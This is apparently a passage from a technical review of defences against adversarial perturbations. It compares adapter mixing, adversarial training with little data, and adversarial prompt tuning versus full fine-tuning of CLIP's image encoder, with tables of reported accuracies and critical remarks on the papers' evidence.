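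The defence also works less well when the defender doesn't know which inputs have been altered. On a test set that was half clean and half altered by TextBugger, the adversarially trained prefix scored 60.7% alone, 69.7% with one fixed setting for the extra prefix, and 74.7% with a separate setting for each half. The fully fine-tuned model had no test-time defence, so its lower scores in the table are weak evidence about full fine-tuning. An attacker who accounts for the extra prefix might also do more damage.

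### Mixing a clean and an adversarial adapter

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, adjust the model for each input too, but without any optimisation at test time. They train one adapter on clean text and another on attacked text, then use a weighted average of the two:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the frozen backbone. The weight $\beta$ depends on how uncertain the model is about the input, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, $H = -\sum p \log p$. With the clean adapter in place, a first estimate of the weight is

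$$\alpha = \frac{H_{\max} - H(x)}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}},$$

where $H_{\max}$ and $H_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest entropies on 100 clean training examples. The adversarial adapter's entropy gives a second estimate, and $\beta$ is the average of the two. Suppose the clean entropies range from 0.05 to 0.65 and a new input has an entropy of 0.50. The first estimate is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If the second is 0.35, $\beta$ is 0.30, and the adversarial adapter gets 70% of the weight.

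Nguyen and Le tested this with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on five classification tasks, using four attacks that replace words and two that mainly misspell them. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy when the defender has trained on the same attack.

| Training | Clean, word attacks | Attacked, word attacks | Clean, character attacks | Attacked, character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.7% | 49.7% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
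| Attacked text only | 55.7% | 72.8% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| One model on both | 89.8% | 65.6% | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| Two whole models, averaged | 77.1% | 59.8% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Two adapters, averaged equally | 90.6% | 66.7% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| Two adapters, mixed for each input | 91.6% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 76.6% |

(For the model trained on attacked text only, the paper's summary gives 69.8% under word attacks, but its scores for the separate datasets average 72.8%.)

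The third row is the adversarially trained baseline. Nguyen and Le don't say that it is fully fine-tuned, but their notation and training settings indicate that it is. Mixing adapters beats the baseline by 5 to 6 points on attacked text and about 2 on clean text. It also does better on attacks not used in training. With three word attacks in training and a different one at test time, the mixed adapters scored 69.1% and the baseline 64.0%.

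These results show an advantage of freezing the backbone. Two adapters that share a backbone can be averaged with little loss, whereas averaging two separately tuned models lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 21 points more across BERT and RoBERTa. The results don't show that an adapter is more robust than a full model, because the paper has no single adapter trained on both kinds of text, which would be the matching comparison.

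The test is also flawed, because its attacked examples must have come from an attack on a model other than the one being tested. The model trained only on attacked text scored 78.7% on attacked text and 53.1% on clean text, but robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy when an attack targets the model being tested.

After training only on SST-2 sentences altered by PWWS, BERT classified 82.6% of attacked sentences correctly but only 19.3% of clean ones, far worse than guessing. It had apparently learned cues that indicate the opposite label in ordinary text. The adversarial adapter may likewise help partly by recognising traces of a known attack. Attacking the mixed model directly would be a much harder test, especially since word attacks tend to stop as soon as the prediction changes, when the model is still uncertain. An attack that continued until the model was confidently wrong could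 cause the mixing rule to give more weight to the clean adapter.

### Adversarial training with little data

Embedding perturbations can also help a model learn from few examples. Cohen and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) train normally for three epochs, then apply FGSM to the embeddings. For each batch, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embeddings $e$ and update the trainable weights on the perturbed input $e + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. With LoRA, this method took 1.4 times as long per batch and needed almost no extra memory.

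The size of the perturbation strongly affects accuracy. On about 1,000 examples from Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, BERT with LoRA had 66.4% accuracy without perturbations, 72.9% with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, 63.0% with 0.001 and 4.4% with 0.01.

Small perturbations of this kind don't cover spelling mistakes. Deleting a letter from "card" makes the tokenizer, which divides text into units the model knows, split one familiar unit into two rare ones, and their embeddings lie far from the original. For this case Cohen and colleagues list every version $z$ of a sentence $x$ with one edit of a randomly chosen type, such as a deleted or doubled letter, and choose

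$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; \langle g,\, E(z) - E(x)\rangle,$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings. The gradient thus picks the most harmful real edit instead of inventing a vector.

They tested the variant on BLESS, a dataset of relations between words, using the text model DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA and 1,000 training examples. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% on text with deleted letters and from 56.8% to 62.8% on text with swapped letters, while accuracy on clean text hardly changed. Embedding perturbations alone improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point on either type of altered text.

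For question answering, GPT-5.2 wrote altered versions of each training example, and the model was trained on whichever version gave the highest loss. With 200 examples, the share of exact answers from Qwen-2.5-7B with LoRA rose from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean questions and from 47.4% to 69.0% on text with keyboard errors.

The comparison with full fine-tuning covers only how much each method gained from embedding perturbations. The figures below are in percentage points and come from DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77.

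| Method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works much better with parameter-efficient tuning, perhaps because full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples. The table doesn't give the accuracies themselves, so we can't tell from it which model ended up more robust. Full fine-tuning may have gained less only because it had less room to improve.

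The gains are also larger on clean text than on noisy text in every row, so the main effect was to help the models learn the task. LoRA probably needed that help most. In a related test with BERT and 5% of the Banking77 data, LoRA's clean accuracy was 36.3% without perturbations, while adapters reached 58.7%. Because the noise in these tests is random, even a complete table would not measure resistance to an attacker.

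### Language models that generate text

A summary can stay mostly the same after a typing error in the source and still get one crucial fact wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore compare summaries segment by segment. During training, their method matches the segments of the output for a clean input with those for an altered input, and penalises changes in meaning, with extra weight on the segments that change most. It also penalises large LoRA updates to the query and key matrices:

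$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{segments}} + \lambda_2 \sum \|B\|_F\,\|A\|_F.$$

The last term addresses a gap in ordinary LoRA, which limits the rank of an update but not its size. However, smaller updates did not reliably make the model more stable. On biomedical articles, the measure of update size for Mistral-7B was 58 with the new method, compared with 462 with SMART, an older method that compares whole outputs. But typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases caused a larger change in meaning with the new method (0.553 against 0.488, where 0 means no change).

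With BART, the smaller model, the new method and SMART were about level on two sets of news articles. With a T5 model on the biomedical articles, the new method clearly preserved meaning better (0.178 against 0.609 for SMART), but typing errors reduced its summaries' word overlap with the reference by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. Every model in the study uses LoRA, so the results provide no evidence about full fine-tuning. None of the alterations came from an attack that searched for weak points.

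*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* does have a fully fine-tuned baseline.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains language-model classifiers to withstand misleading text added to the end of an input. It combines ReFT, which trains small changes to a model's hidden representations and needs far fewer parameters than LoRA, with a way of generating adversarial examples that takes less computation. Together these cut computation by an average of 29.6% compared with full fine-tuning on perturbed hidden representations. This reduction doesn't show whether the resulting model is more or less robust than the fully fine-tuned one.

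## Adversarially trained prompts for vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes (prompts), so developers can adapt it by training the prompts instead of the network. On a robust backbone, adversarially trained prompts roughly double robust accuracy on the classes used in training. On other classes, the best trained prompts are only slightly more robust than hand-written ones, and some are clearly less robust.

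### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$, and a text encoder, which turns a description of class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector $t_c$. Its developers trained both on about 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that matching pairs get similar vectors. The probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z(x), t_j)/\tau)},$$

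where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. The model picks the class whose description points in the direction closest to the image's.

An attacker can fool this classifier by changing only the image. The developer chooses the descriptions, and they stay the same for every image, so their vectors $t_c$ act like the fixed weights of a last layer. PGD uses gradients through the image encoder to adjust $\delta$ until $z(x+\delta)$ is closer to the vector of a wrong description than to that of the right one.

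Attacks on CLIP are more effective when the attacker knows the prompt's wording. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, tested six wordings and attacked each one with gradients computed from each of the six. With "this is a photo of a" before the class name, CLIP kept 10.6% accuracy over 11 datasets when the attacker used the same words, and 13.8% when the attacker used random letters. The developer's wording also mattered. When it was random letters, worst-case accuracy was 8.5%. They trained the prompt because of this sensitivity.

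### What a learned text prompt can change

A learned prompt replaces "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, which the text encoder reads together with the class name. Training the prompt moves the class vectors $t_c$ and therefore the boundaries between classes. The image encoder stays the same, so training the prompt does not change how far an attacker can move $z(x)$.

Suppose all vectors lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one. The hand-written descriptions of "cat" and "dog" lie at 0° and 60°, so the boundary between them is at 30°. A cat photo lies at 20° and a dog photo at 80°, and an attacker can rotate either photo's vector by up to 25°. Training moves the descriptions to 10° and 90°, and the boundary to 50°. The table gives the cosines.

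| Image | Angle | Cat, before | Dog, before | Cat, after | Dog, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, clean | 20° | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Cat, attacked | 45° | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Dog, attacked | 55° | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Dog, clean | 80° | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Before training, the attack makes the model classify the cat as a dog. After training, the model classifies all four images correctly, although the attacker can still move them just as far. But if the attacker could move images by 35°, the cat could reach 55° and the dog 45°. No text prompt could then set a boundary that protects both, and only changing the image encoder would help.

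Text-prompt tuning is therefore a restricted form of linear probing in which the text encoder must produce the rows of the last layer. The margin condition that Nern and colleagues proved applies here too, with $t_y - t_j$ in place of $W_y - W_j$. Like linear probing, prompt tuning needs a robust backbone. Most of the methods below start from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose image encoder was adversarially trained on ImageNet.

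### Training the text prompt alone

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, introduced AdvPT, which attacks each training image only once:

1. Use ten PGD steps at 8/255 to push each image's vector away from its original value.
2. Store the resulting vectors $e'_i$ and set the image encoder aside.
3. Train 32 prompt vectors $V$ to match the stored vectors to the right classes:

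$$\min_V\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(y_i \mid e'_i;\, V).$$

AdvPT is an exception to the rule that freezing weights saves little time in adversarial training. Its attack doesn't depend on the prompt, so it only has to be run once. On a dataset of pet photos, AdvPT took less than a tenth of the time of ordinary adversarial training. The paper doesn't report the number of training images per class.

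Zhang and colleagues tested standard CLIP models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On ViT-B/16, average accuracy under PGD over eight datasets rose from 13.6% with hand-written prompts to 37.0% with AdvPT. Under AutoAttack, CLIP with hand-written prompts fell to 0%, while AdvPT kept between 3% and 30%, depending on the dataset and model. These scores are surprisingly high for a standard image encoder at such a large budget, probably because the attacker in these tests does not know about the learned prompt. The PGD attack pushes the image's vector away from its original position without aiming at any class boundary.

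Adversarial prompt tuning (APT), the method of Li, Guan and colleagues, generates new adversarial examples against the current prompt at every training step:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, v)\right].$$

Here $v$ contains the prompt vectors, which can be shared across classes or separate for each class. The prompts were much less robust when the attacks during training used a fixed wording, as they in effect do in AdvPT. Training used 1, 4 or 16 images per class or all the data, at budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. A single learned "word", a vector of 512 numbers, raised accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points on average over 11 datasets. In the best setting, the gains were 26.4 and 16.7 points.

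*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods under an attacker who knows the learned prompt. Both methods used the TeCoA backbone and prompts shared by all classes. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets at 4/255.

| Prompt | Training images | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
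| Hand-written | None | 33.1% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| AdvPT | 16 per class | 53.0% | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| APT | 16 per class | 51.1% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| AdvPT | All | 58.8% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| APT | All | 54.9% | 23.7% | 19.6% |

(For ImageNet, "all" means 100 images per class.) AdvPT beats hand-written prompts by at most 5 points here, compared with 23 points in its original tests. Most of the original gain probably depended on the attacker not knowing the prompt, although the backbone and budget also differ. APT roughly doubles robust accuracy under PGD.

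Text prompts are a restricted form of linear probing, and results in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the restriction helps when data are scarce. The paper lists scores at 4/255 on six datasets for APT with a shared prompt and for adversarial linear probing, both with the same frozen encoders. APT was more robust on four datasets with one image per class and on all six with four images per class. With 16 images per class or all the data, linear probing was more robust on five of the six. On ImageNet with one image per class, robust accuracy was 11.2% for APT and 3.3% for linear probing. On Caltech101 (everyday objects) with all the data, it was 63.5% for APT and 67.0% for linear probing. What the text encoder has learned about the class names is a useful starting point, but it becomes a constraint when there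 are enough training images.

A learned prompt vector usually doesn't match any real word. In *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead search for robust prompts made of real words.

### Prompts in both encoders

Prompts in the image encoder can do what text prompts can't, because they change how the encoder responds to a perturbation. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, put two trainable vectors into each of the first nine blocks of both encoders and compute the text vectors from the image ones by a linear projection. Their method, FAP, minimises

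$$L = \mathrm{CE}(s(x), y) + \lambda\,\big(\cos(z(x), z(\tilde x)) + 1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x), s(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attacked image, $s$ the class probabilities, CE the cross-entropy loss and KL a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Without the middle factor, which contains the cosine, this would be the TRADES objective applied to prompts.

The middle factor pushes the clean and attacked image vectors *apart*. This makes the features less stable, which would seem to hurt robustness under the margin condition, but it can still work if the text prompts learn to ignore the directions in which the features move. Zhou, Lin and colleagues argue that, without this factor, training produces perturbations too small to teach the model much. Adding it raised robust accuracy from 37.7% to 39.2% on seen classes and from 21.2% to 23.7% on unseen ones. The evidence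 for it is weak because those gains are about as large as the variation between runs (2.2 and 2.6 points in their main experiment).

They also found that this kind of objective can fail. When they computed the image prompts from the text prompts instead, training sometimes produced text prompts that gave clean and attacked images the same scores, which makes the KL term zero but leaves the classifier useless.

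With 16 training images per class and a perturbation budget of 1/255, FAP had 70.5% clean and 38.1% robust accuracy on seen classes. A baseline with prompts in both encoders but a loss only on adversarial images had 59.0% and 32.4%. On unseen classes, their robust accuracy was nearly the same (21.9% for FAP and 21.6% for the baseline). Training FAP on 16 images per ImageNet class took 0.7 days on one GPU and gave an average robust accuracy of 25.1% on other datasets. An older method with image prompts reached 25.2% after training on all of ImageNet for 50 days.

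Consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning (CAPT), by Yang and colleagues, also trains prompts in the first nine layers of both encoders, and adds a frozen copy of CLIP as a guide:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(s(x), y) + \lambda\big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(s(\tilde x), s(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(s(\tilde x), s_0(x))\big].$$

Here $s_0$ gives the frozen copy's probabilities. Answers on attacked images should therefore agree both with the tuned model's answers on clean images and with the frozen model's. The weight $\alpha$ should depend on which of the two is more reliable, but the published formula is

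$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell}},$$

where $\ell_0$ and $\ell$ are the losses of the frozen and the tuned model on the clean image. If the frozen model has a loss of 2 and the tuned one a loss of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.73, so the *less* reliable model gets more weight. A minus sign may be missing in both exponents.

With 16 images per class and a perturbation budget of 4/255, CAPT had 61.0% clean and 21.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 40.8% and 12.2% for APT. CAPT was more robust than APT in all 24 comparisons at this budget (six datasets with four amounts of data each), but less robust in 11 of the 24 at 1/255. With one image per class on the pets dataset, it had 41.5% robust accuracy, compared with 61.4% for APT and 58.6% for a hand-written prompt.

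The size of the lead at 4/255 is hard to explain. FAP trains similar prompts, yet it reached only 40.3% clean and 12.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet in *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). That test used 16 images per class and the same perturbation budget, and it also started from TeCoA. CAPT uses more prompt vectors and many more epochs, which may account for some of the gap, but neither paper compares the two methods directly.

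In an experiment on classifying car models, CAPT's full objective gave much higher clean accuracy than training on adversarial images alone, which is APT's loss (76.1% versus 44.4%). Robust accuracy was slightly lower (35.7% versus 36.7%).

### Several text prompts combined

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues return to text prompts and train several at once. Their method is adversarial mixture prompt tuning (AMPT, also known as MoAPT). In a preliminary test on five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors were on average 4.3 points more robust than one prompt of 64, and also more accurate on clean images. AMPT usually trains eight prompts and mixes their class vectors differently for each image:

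$$t_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, t_c^{k}, \qquad w(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(R(z(x))/\tau_w\big).$$

The router $R$ is a small two-layer network trained to minimise cross-entropy on adversarial images, as in APT. Because the weights depend on the image, the boundaries between classes no longer have to be flat. The attacker can also influence the weights, and the attack in these experiments accounts for this. The image encoder is still frozen, so the attacker can move the image's vector as far as before.

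AMPT improved only slightly on APT. At 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD was 20.9% for AMPT and 20.3% for APT with 16 images per class, and 25.9% and 23.7% with all the data. About half of the second gain comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where APT's score is lower under PGD (24.5%) than under AutoAttack (29.8%). AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the PGD score may be a misprint. When each class had its own prompt vectors, AMPT's lead shrank to 0.3 points.

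Zhao and colleagues also trained prompts on Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets. In their results, hand-written prompts had the highest average robust accuracy at 6.7%, followed by AMPT at 4.9% and APT at 3.4%. Clean accuracy followed the same order, at 27.4%, 18.4% and 14.8%. They present AMPT's advantage over APT as better generalisation, but both learned prompts made the model less accurate on average across these datasets than hand-written prompts did.

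### Seen and unseen classes

The same failure appears within a single dataset. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained prompts on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested the two halves separately. On EuroSAT at 4/255, APT raised robust accuracy on the seen classes from 23.5% to 54.8% but lowered it on the unseen classes from 22.4% to 5.3%. APT's clean accuracy on the unseen classes was 12%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

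They call this "robust generalization overfitting". On Caltech101, the loss on attacked images of seen classes stayed level during training, while the loss on unseen classes rose. The same gap appeared with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs.

Their explanation is that prompts learn shortcuts, features that separate the training classes but carry no meaning for other classes. In an artificial two-dimensional example, one feature is meaningful and the other is a shortcut that separates the two classes twice as widely. Adversarial training relies mainly on the shortcut. When the shortcut is reversed for new classes, robust accuracy drops to 0%.

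The remedy, adversarial disentangled prompt tuning, trains decoy prompts to pick up the shortcuts so that the real prompt can avoid them. At each step it updates one decoy and then the target prompt, with the losses

$$L_{\text{decoy}} = \mathrm{CE}(\tilde x, t_d, y) + \alpha \cos(t_d, t_H),$$

$$L_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{CE}(\tilde x, t_t, y) + \beta\,\|t_t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar t_t, \bar t_d).$$

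Here $t_d$, $t_t$ and $t_H$ are the class vectors from the decoy, target and hand-written prompts, and a bar means the average over classes. Training pushes the decoy to classify adversarial images while keeping it away from the hand-written descriptions. It keeps the target close to those descriptions and at right angles to the decoy. The developer discards the decoys after training.

The next table gives averages over 11 datasets at 4/255 under 100-step PGD, all with the TeCoA backbone. The attack success rates are calculated from these averages.

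| Prompts | Seen, clean | Seen, robust | Unseen, clean | Unseen, robust | Unseen, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% | 61.7% |
| APT (text) | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% | 63.6% |
| Decoys (text) | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% | 59.9% |
| FAP (both encoders) | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% | 59.3% |
| Decoys (both encoders) | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% | 57.1% |

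Decoys recover 4.7 of the 5.2 points of unseen-class robustness that APT loses, with no loss on seen classes. With prompts in both encoders, they improve on FAP by 1.6 points. The order on unseen classes is the same at 1/255, with APT at 31.7%, text decoys at 38.0%, FAP at 43.3%, and decoys in both encoders at 45.9%. Hand-written prompts reach 41.6%.

The last column suggests that the name "robust generalization overfitting" is a little misleading. APT loses 12 points of *clean* accuracy on unseen classes, but the attack overturns nearly the same share of its correct answers as with hand-written prompts. The prompt has mostly become worse at recognising new classes even without an attack, which is also a known problem with ordinary prompt tuning.

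That would also explain why the term that keeps the target close to the hand-written descriptions matters most. Without it, robust accuracy on unseen classes fell from 15.7% to 12.5%, compared with 13.2% without the right-angle term and 14.8% without the pool of decoys. The decoys influence the target only through the right-angle term, so removing either should have about the same effect, unless a single decoy remained when the pool was removed. In either case, staying close to the hand-written wording accounts for a good part of the improvement over APT.

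Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for unseen classes, which is weaker than it sounds. They assume that image vectors split into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and that hand-written descriptions classify the meaningful part with a margin of at least $\gamma$ on all but a share $\zeta$ of images. If

$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\varepsilon_U,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the target's largest distance from the hand-written vectors and $\varepsilon_U$ its largest shortcut component, the target's error rate is at most $\zeta$. But under these assumptions, hand-written prompts also get every image outside that share right. Since they fail on about 84% of attacked images from unseen classes, $\zeta$ must be at least 84% for a guarantee against the same attacks. The theorem can't promise that a learned prompt will do better than the wording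 it started from.

Stronger attacks narrow the differences further. Under AutoAttack on ten of the datasets, accuracy on unseen classes was 13.2% with hand-written prompts, 12.2% with FAP, 12.6% with text decoys and 13.8% with decoys in both encoders. An attack that uses the decoys to choose which wrong classes to target lowered the text version's accuracy from 15.7% to 13.7% on unseen classes and from 27.5% to 23.6% on seen ones.

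The backbone makes a larger difference than the prompt design. In its original experiments on ordinary pretrained CLIP, FAP had 38.1% robust accuracy on seen classes and 21.9% on unseen ones at 1/255. On TeCoA, Chen and colleagues measured 57.3% and 43.3% with the same number of images. But they also found that OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, kept 35.4% on seen classes at 4/255 with a text prompt alone, more than TeCoA did. This would be very surprising unless OpenCLIP's image encoder had also been adversarially trained, because a text prompt can't make an unstable image encoder stable.

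On TeCoA's larger version, ViT-L/14, and on FARE, another adversarially trained CLIP, learned text prompts again did worse on unseen classes than hand-written ones. Decoys in both encoders did better, by 0.8 points on TeCoA and 4.8 on FARE. Text-only methods have a simpler fix. Because they leave the image encoder unchanged, a developer can use the learned prompt for the classes it was trained on and go back to "a photo of a" when the task involves only new ones. This is harder with prompts in the image encoder, because they change every image's vector and removing them means running the encoder again.

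## Prompts, LoRA and full adversarial fine-tuning compared in CLIP

Adversarially training CLIP's whole image encoder makes CLIP more robust on new datasets than training visual prompts on the same images with the same loss. There seems to be no equally direct comparison for LoRA. LoRA scores very high after adversarial training on a few examples, but the main experiments don't include a fully fine-tuned model.

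Full fine-tuning here means updating every weight of the image encoder. The text encoder stays frozen, since the attacks change only the images.

### Three ways to retrain the image encoder

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA, the method that produced the robust backbone in most of the prompt experiments above. TeCoA trains the image encoder with the usual adversarial training loss, using CLIP's text vectors as a fixed last layer. After training on one dataset, a developer can swap in descriptions of any other classes. Robustness on classes not used in tuning is called zero-shot robustness.

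*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this loss has two problems. First, it fits image vectors only to the descriptions of the training classes, so it can badly distort how images relate to other descriptions. Second, it depends only on the angle between vectors, so training can change the lengths of image vectors arbitrarily, and that harms language models that take CLIP's vectors as input.

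Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder $z_0$ gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|z(x+\delta) - z_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

They prove that small changes to an image vector cause only small changes in its cosine with any description $t$:

$$|\cos(z(x),t) - \cos(z_0(x),t)| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|z_0(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|z(x)\|_2}\right)\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2.$$

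The same inequality holds for any two vectors, including $z(x+\delta)$ and $z_0(x)$. If the original vector has length 10 and the attacked one lies within 0.5 of it, each cosine changes by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 keeps its lead. FARE's training thus reduces the distance an attacker can move the features, which is the quantity that matters in Nern and colleagues' margin condition.

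A retrained encoder can also replace the original inside a larger model, which a text prompt for a classifier can't do. Schlarmann and colleagues put theirs into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest. With encoders trained at 4/255, the average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks was 65.0 for FARE and 55.2 for TeCoA, compared with 76.2 for the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, FARE scored 26.3, TeCoA 24.0 and the original CLIP 1.0.

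PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(s(\tilde x), y) + \mathrm{KL}(s(\tilde x), s_0(\tilde x)) + \mathrm{KL}(s(\tilde x), s(x)).$$

As before, $\tilde x$ is the attacked image, and $s$ and $s_0$ are the class probabilities from the tuned and the original model. The second term keeps the tuned model close to the original, and the third makes its predictions on clean and attacked images agree. On average over 16 datasets, adding the second term raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the third raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The second term therefore mostly protects clean accuracy, and most of the gain in robustness comes from the third.

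### The same losses with full fine-tuning and with visual prompts

Wang and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with both losses, once by updating the whole image encoder and once by training visual prompts. The prompts are a trainable pattern added to the pixels and trainable vectors placed among the image patches. Training and testing both used a budget of 1/255, and the test used ten PGD steps. The averages for the other 15 datasets are the published 16-dataset averages recalculated without TinyImageNet.

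| Loss | Trained part | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, robust | 15 others, clean | 15 others, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 56.0% | 0.4% | 60.2% | 18.5% |
| TeCoA | Image encoder | 48.8% | 19.3% | 46.9% | 27.5% |
| TeCoA | Visual prompts | 44.9% | 18.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | 46.9% | 14.8% | 56.3% | 33.1% |
| PMG-AFT | Visual prompts | 52.1% | 20.7% | 35.0% | 22.9% |

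(The two fully tuned models' clean scores on PCAM, a medical dataset, are identical to their scores on car models and lower than their robust scores on PCAM. They are probably copying errors, and the published averages fit higher values.)

On the 15 other datasets, full fine-tuning was 9 to 10 points more robust with either loss. It was more robust in 28 of the 30 single-dataset comparisons. Both exceptions were on PCAM, which has two classes, so guessing scores about 50%.

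The prompts trail full fine-tuning mostly in clean accuracy, where the gap is about 20 points. The attack changed about 34% of the prompts' correct answers to wrong ones, compared with about 41% for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' text prompts showed the same pattern on unseen classes. Training fewer weights did not prevent overfitting to the training dataset here, and the prompts transferred worse than the fully tuned encoder.

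The prompts seem to match or beat full fine-tuning on TinyImageNet itself, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/512, which suggests a test on 512 images and a sampling error of about 2 points per score. Wang and colleagues' fully tuned model may also have been poorly trained, since a fully tuned encoder can evidently fit this dataset much better. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), TeCoA reached 70.9% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy on TinyImageNet with the same learning rate, budget and number of attack steps.

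PGD was also a rather weak attack. Untuned CLIP kept 17.4% accuracy over all 16 datasets under PGD but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the fully tuned encoders from 27.0% to 10.3% with TeCoA and from 32.0% to 17.9% with PMG-AFT. The published AutoAttack results don't include the prompts, so the size of their deficit under a stronger attack is unknown.

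The comparison also does not cover larger budgets, because Wang and colleagues compared only fully tuned encoders when they trained at 2/255 and 4/255. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports low scores for all such encoders at 4/255. After training at 4/255 on TinyImageNet, average robust accuracy on 16 other datasets was 10.0% for TeCoA, 10.7% for PMG-AFT and 3.7% for FARE.

Tuning prompts was faster than tuning the full encoder. An epoch took 364 seconds instead of 551 with TeCoA's loss, and 661 instead of 849 with PMG-AFT's.

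Mao and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning gave more zero-shot robustness than visual prompts when the loss used text, and less when it did not. A likely reason is that without text in the loss, updating every weight can destroy the match between image vectors and the descriptions, while prompts are less able to do so. Both losses in the table use text, so they favour full fine-tuning.

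### Few-shot prompts and retrained encoders

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the older methods on ImageNet at 1/255. TeCoA reaches 18.9% robust and 34.9% clean accuracy, FARE reaches 14.0% and 48.8%, and FAP, which trains prompts in both encoders, reaches 22.3% and 55.2%. Prompts therefore appear to beat full fine-tuning on both measures.

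According to the caption, all the methods were trained on ImageNet for five epochs. But the scores for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE match those in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* to two decimals on all ten datasets, and that paper trained its encoders on TinyImageNet. The comparison is therefore probably between prompts trained on full-size ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes and encoders trained on downsized ones from 200. ImageNet is also the training dataset for the prompts.

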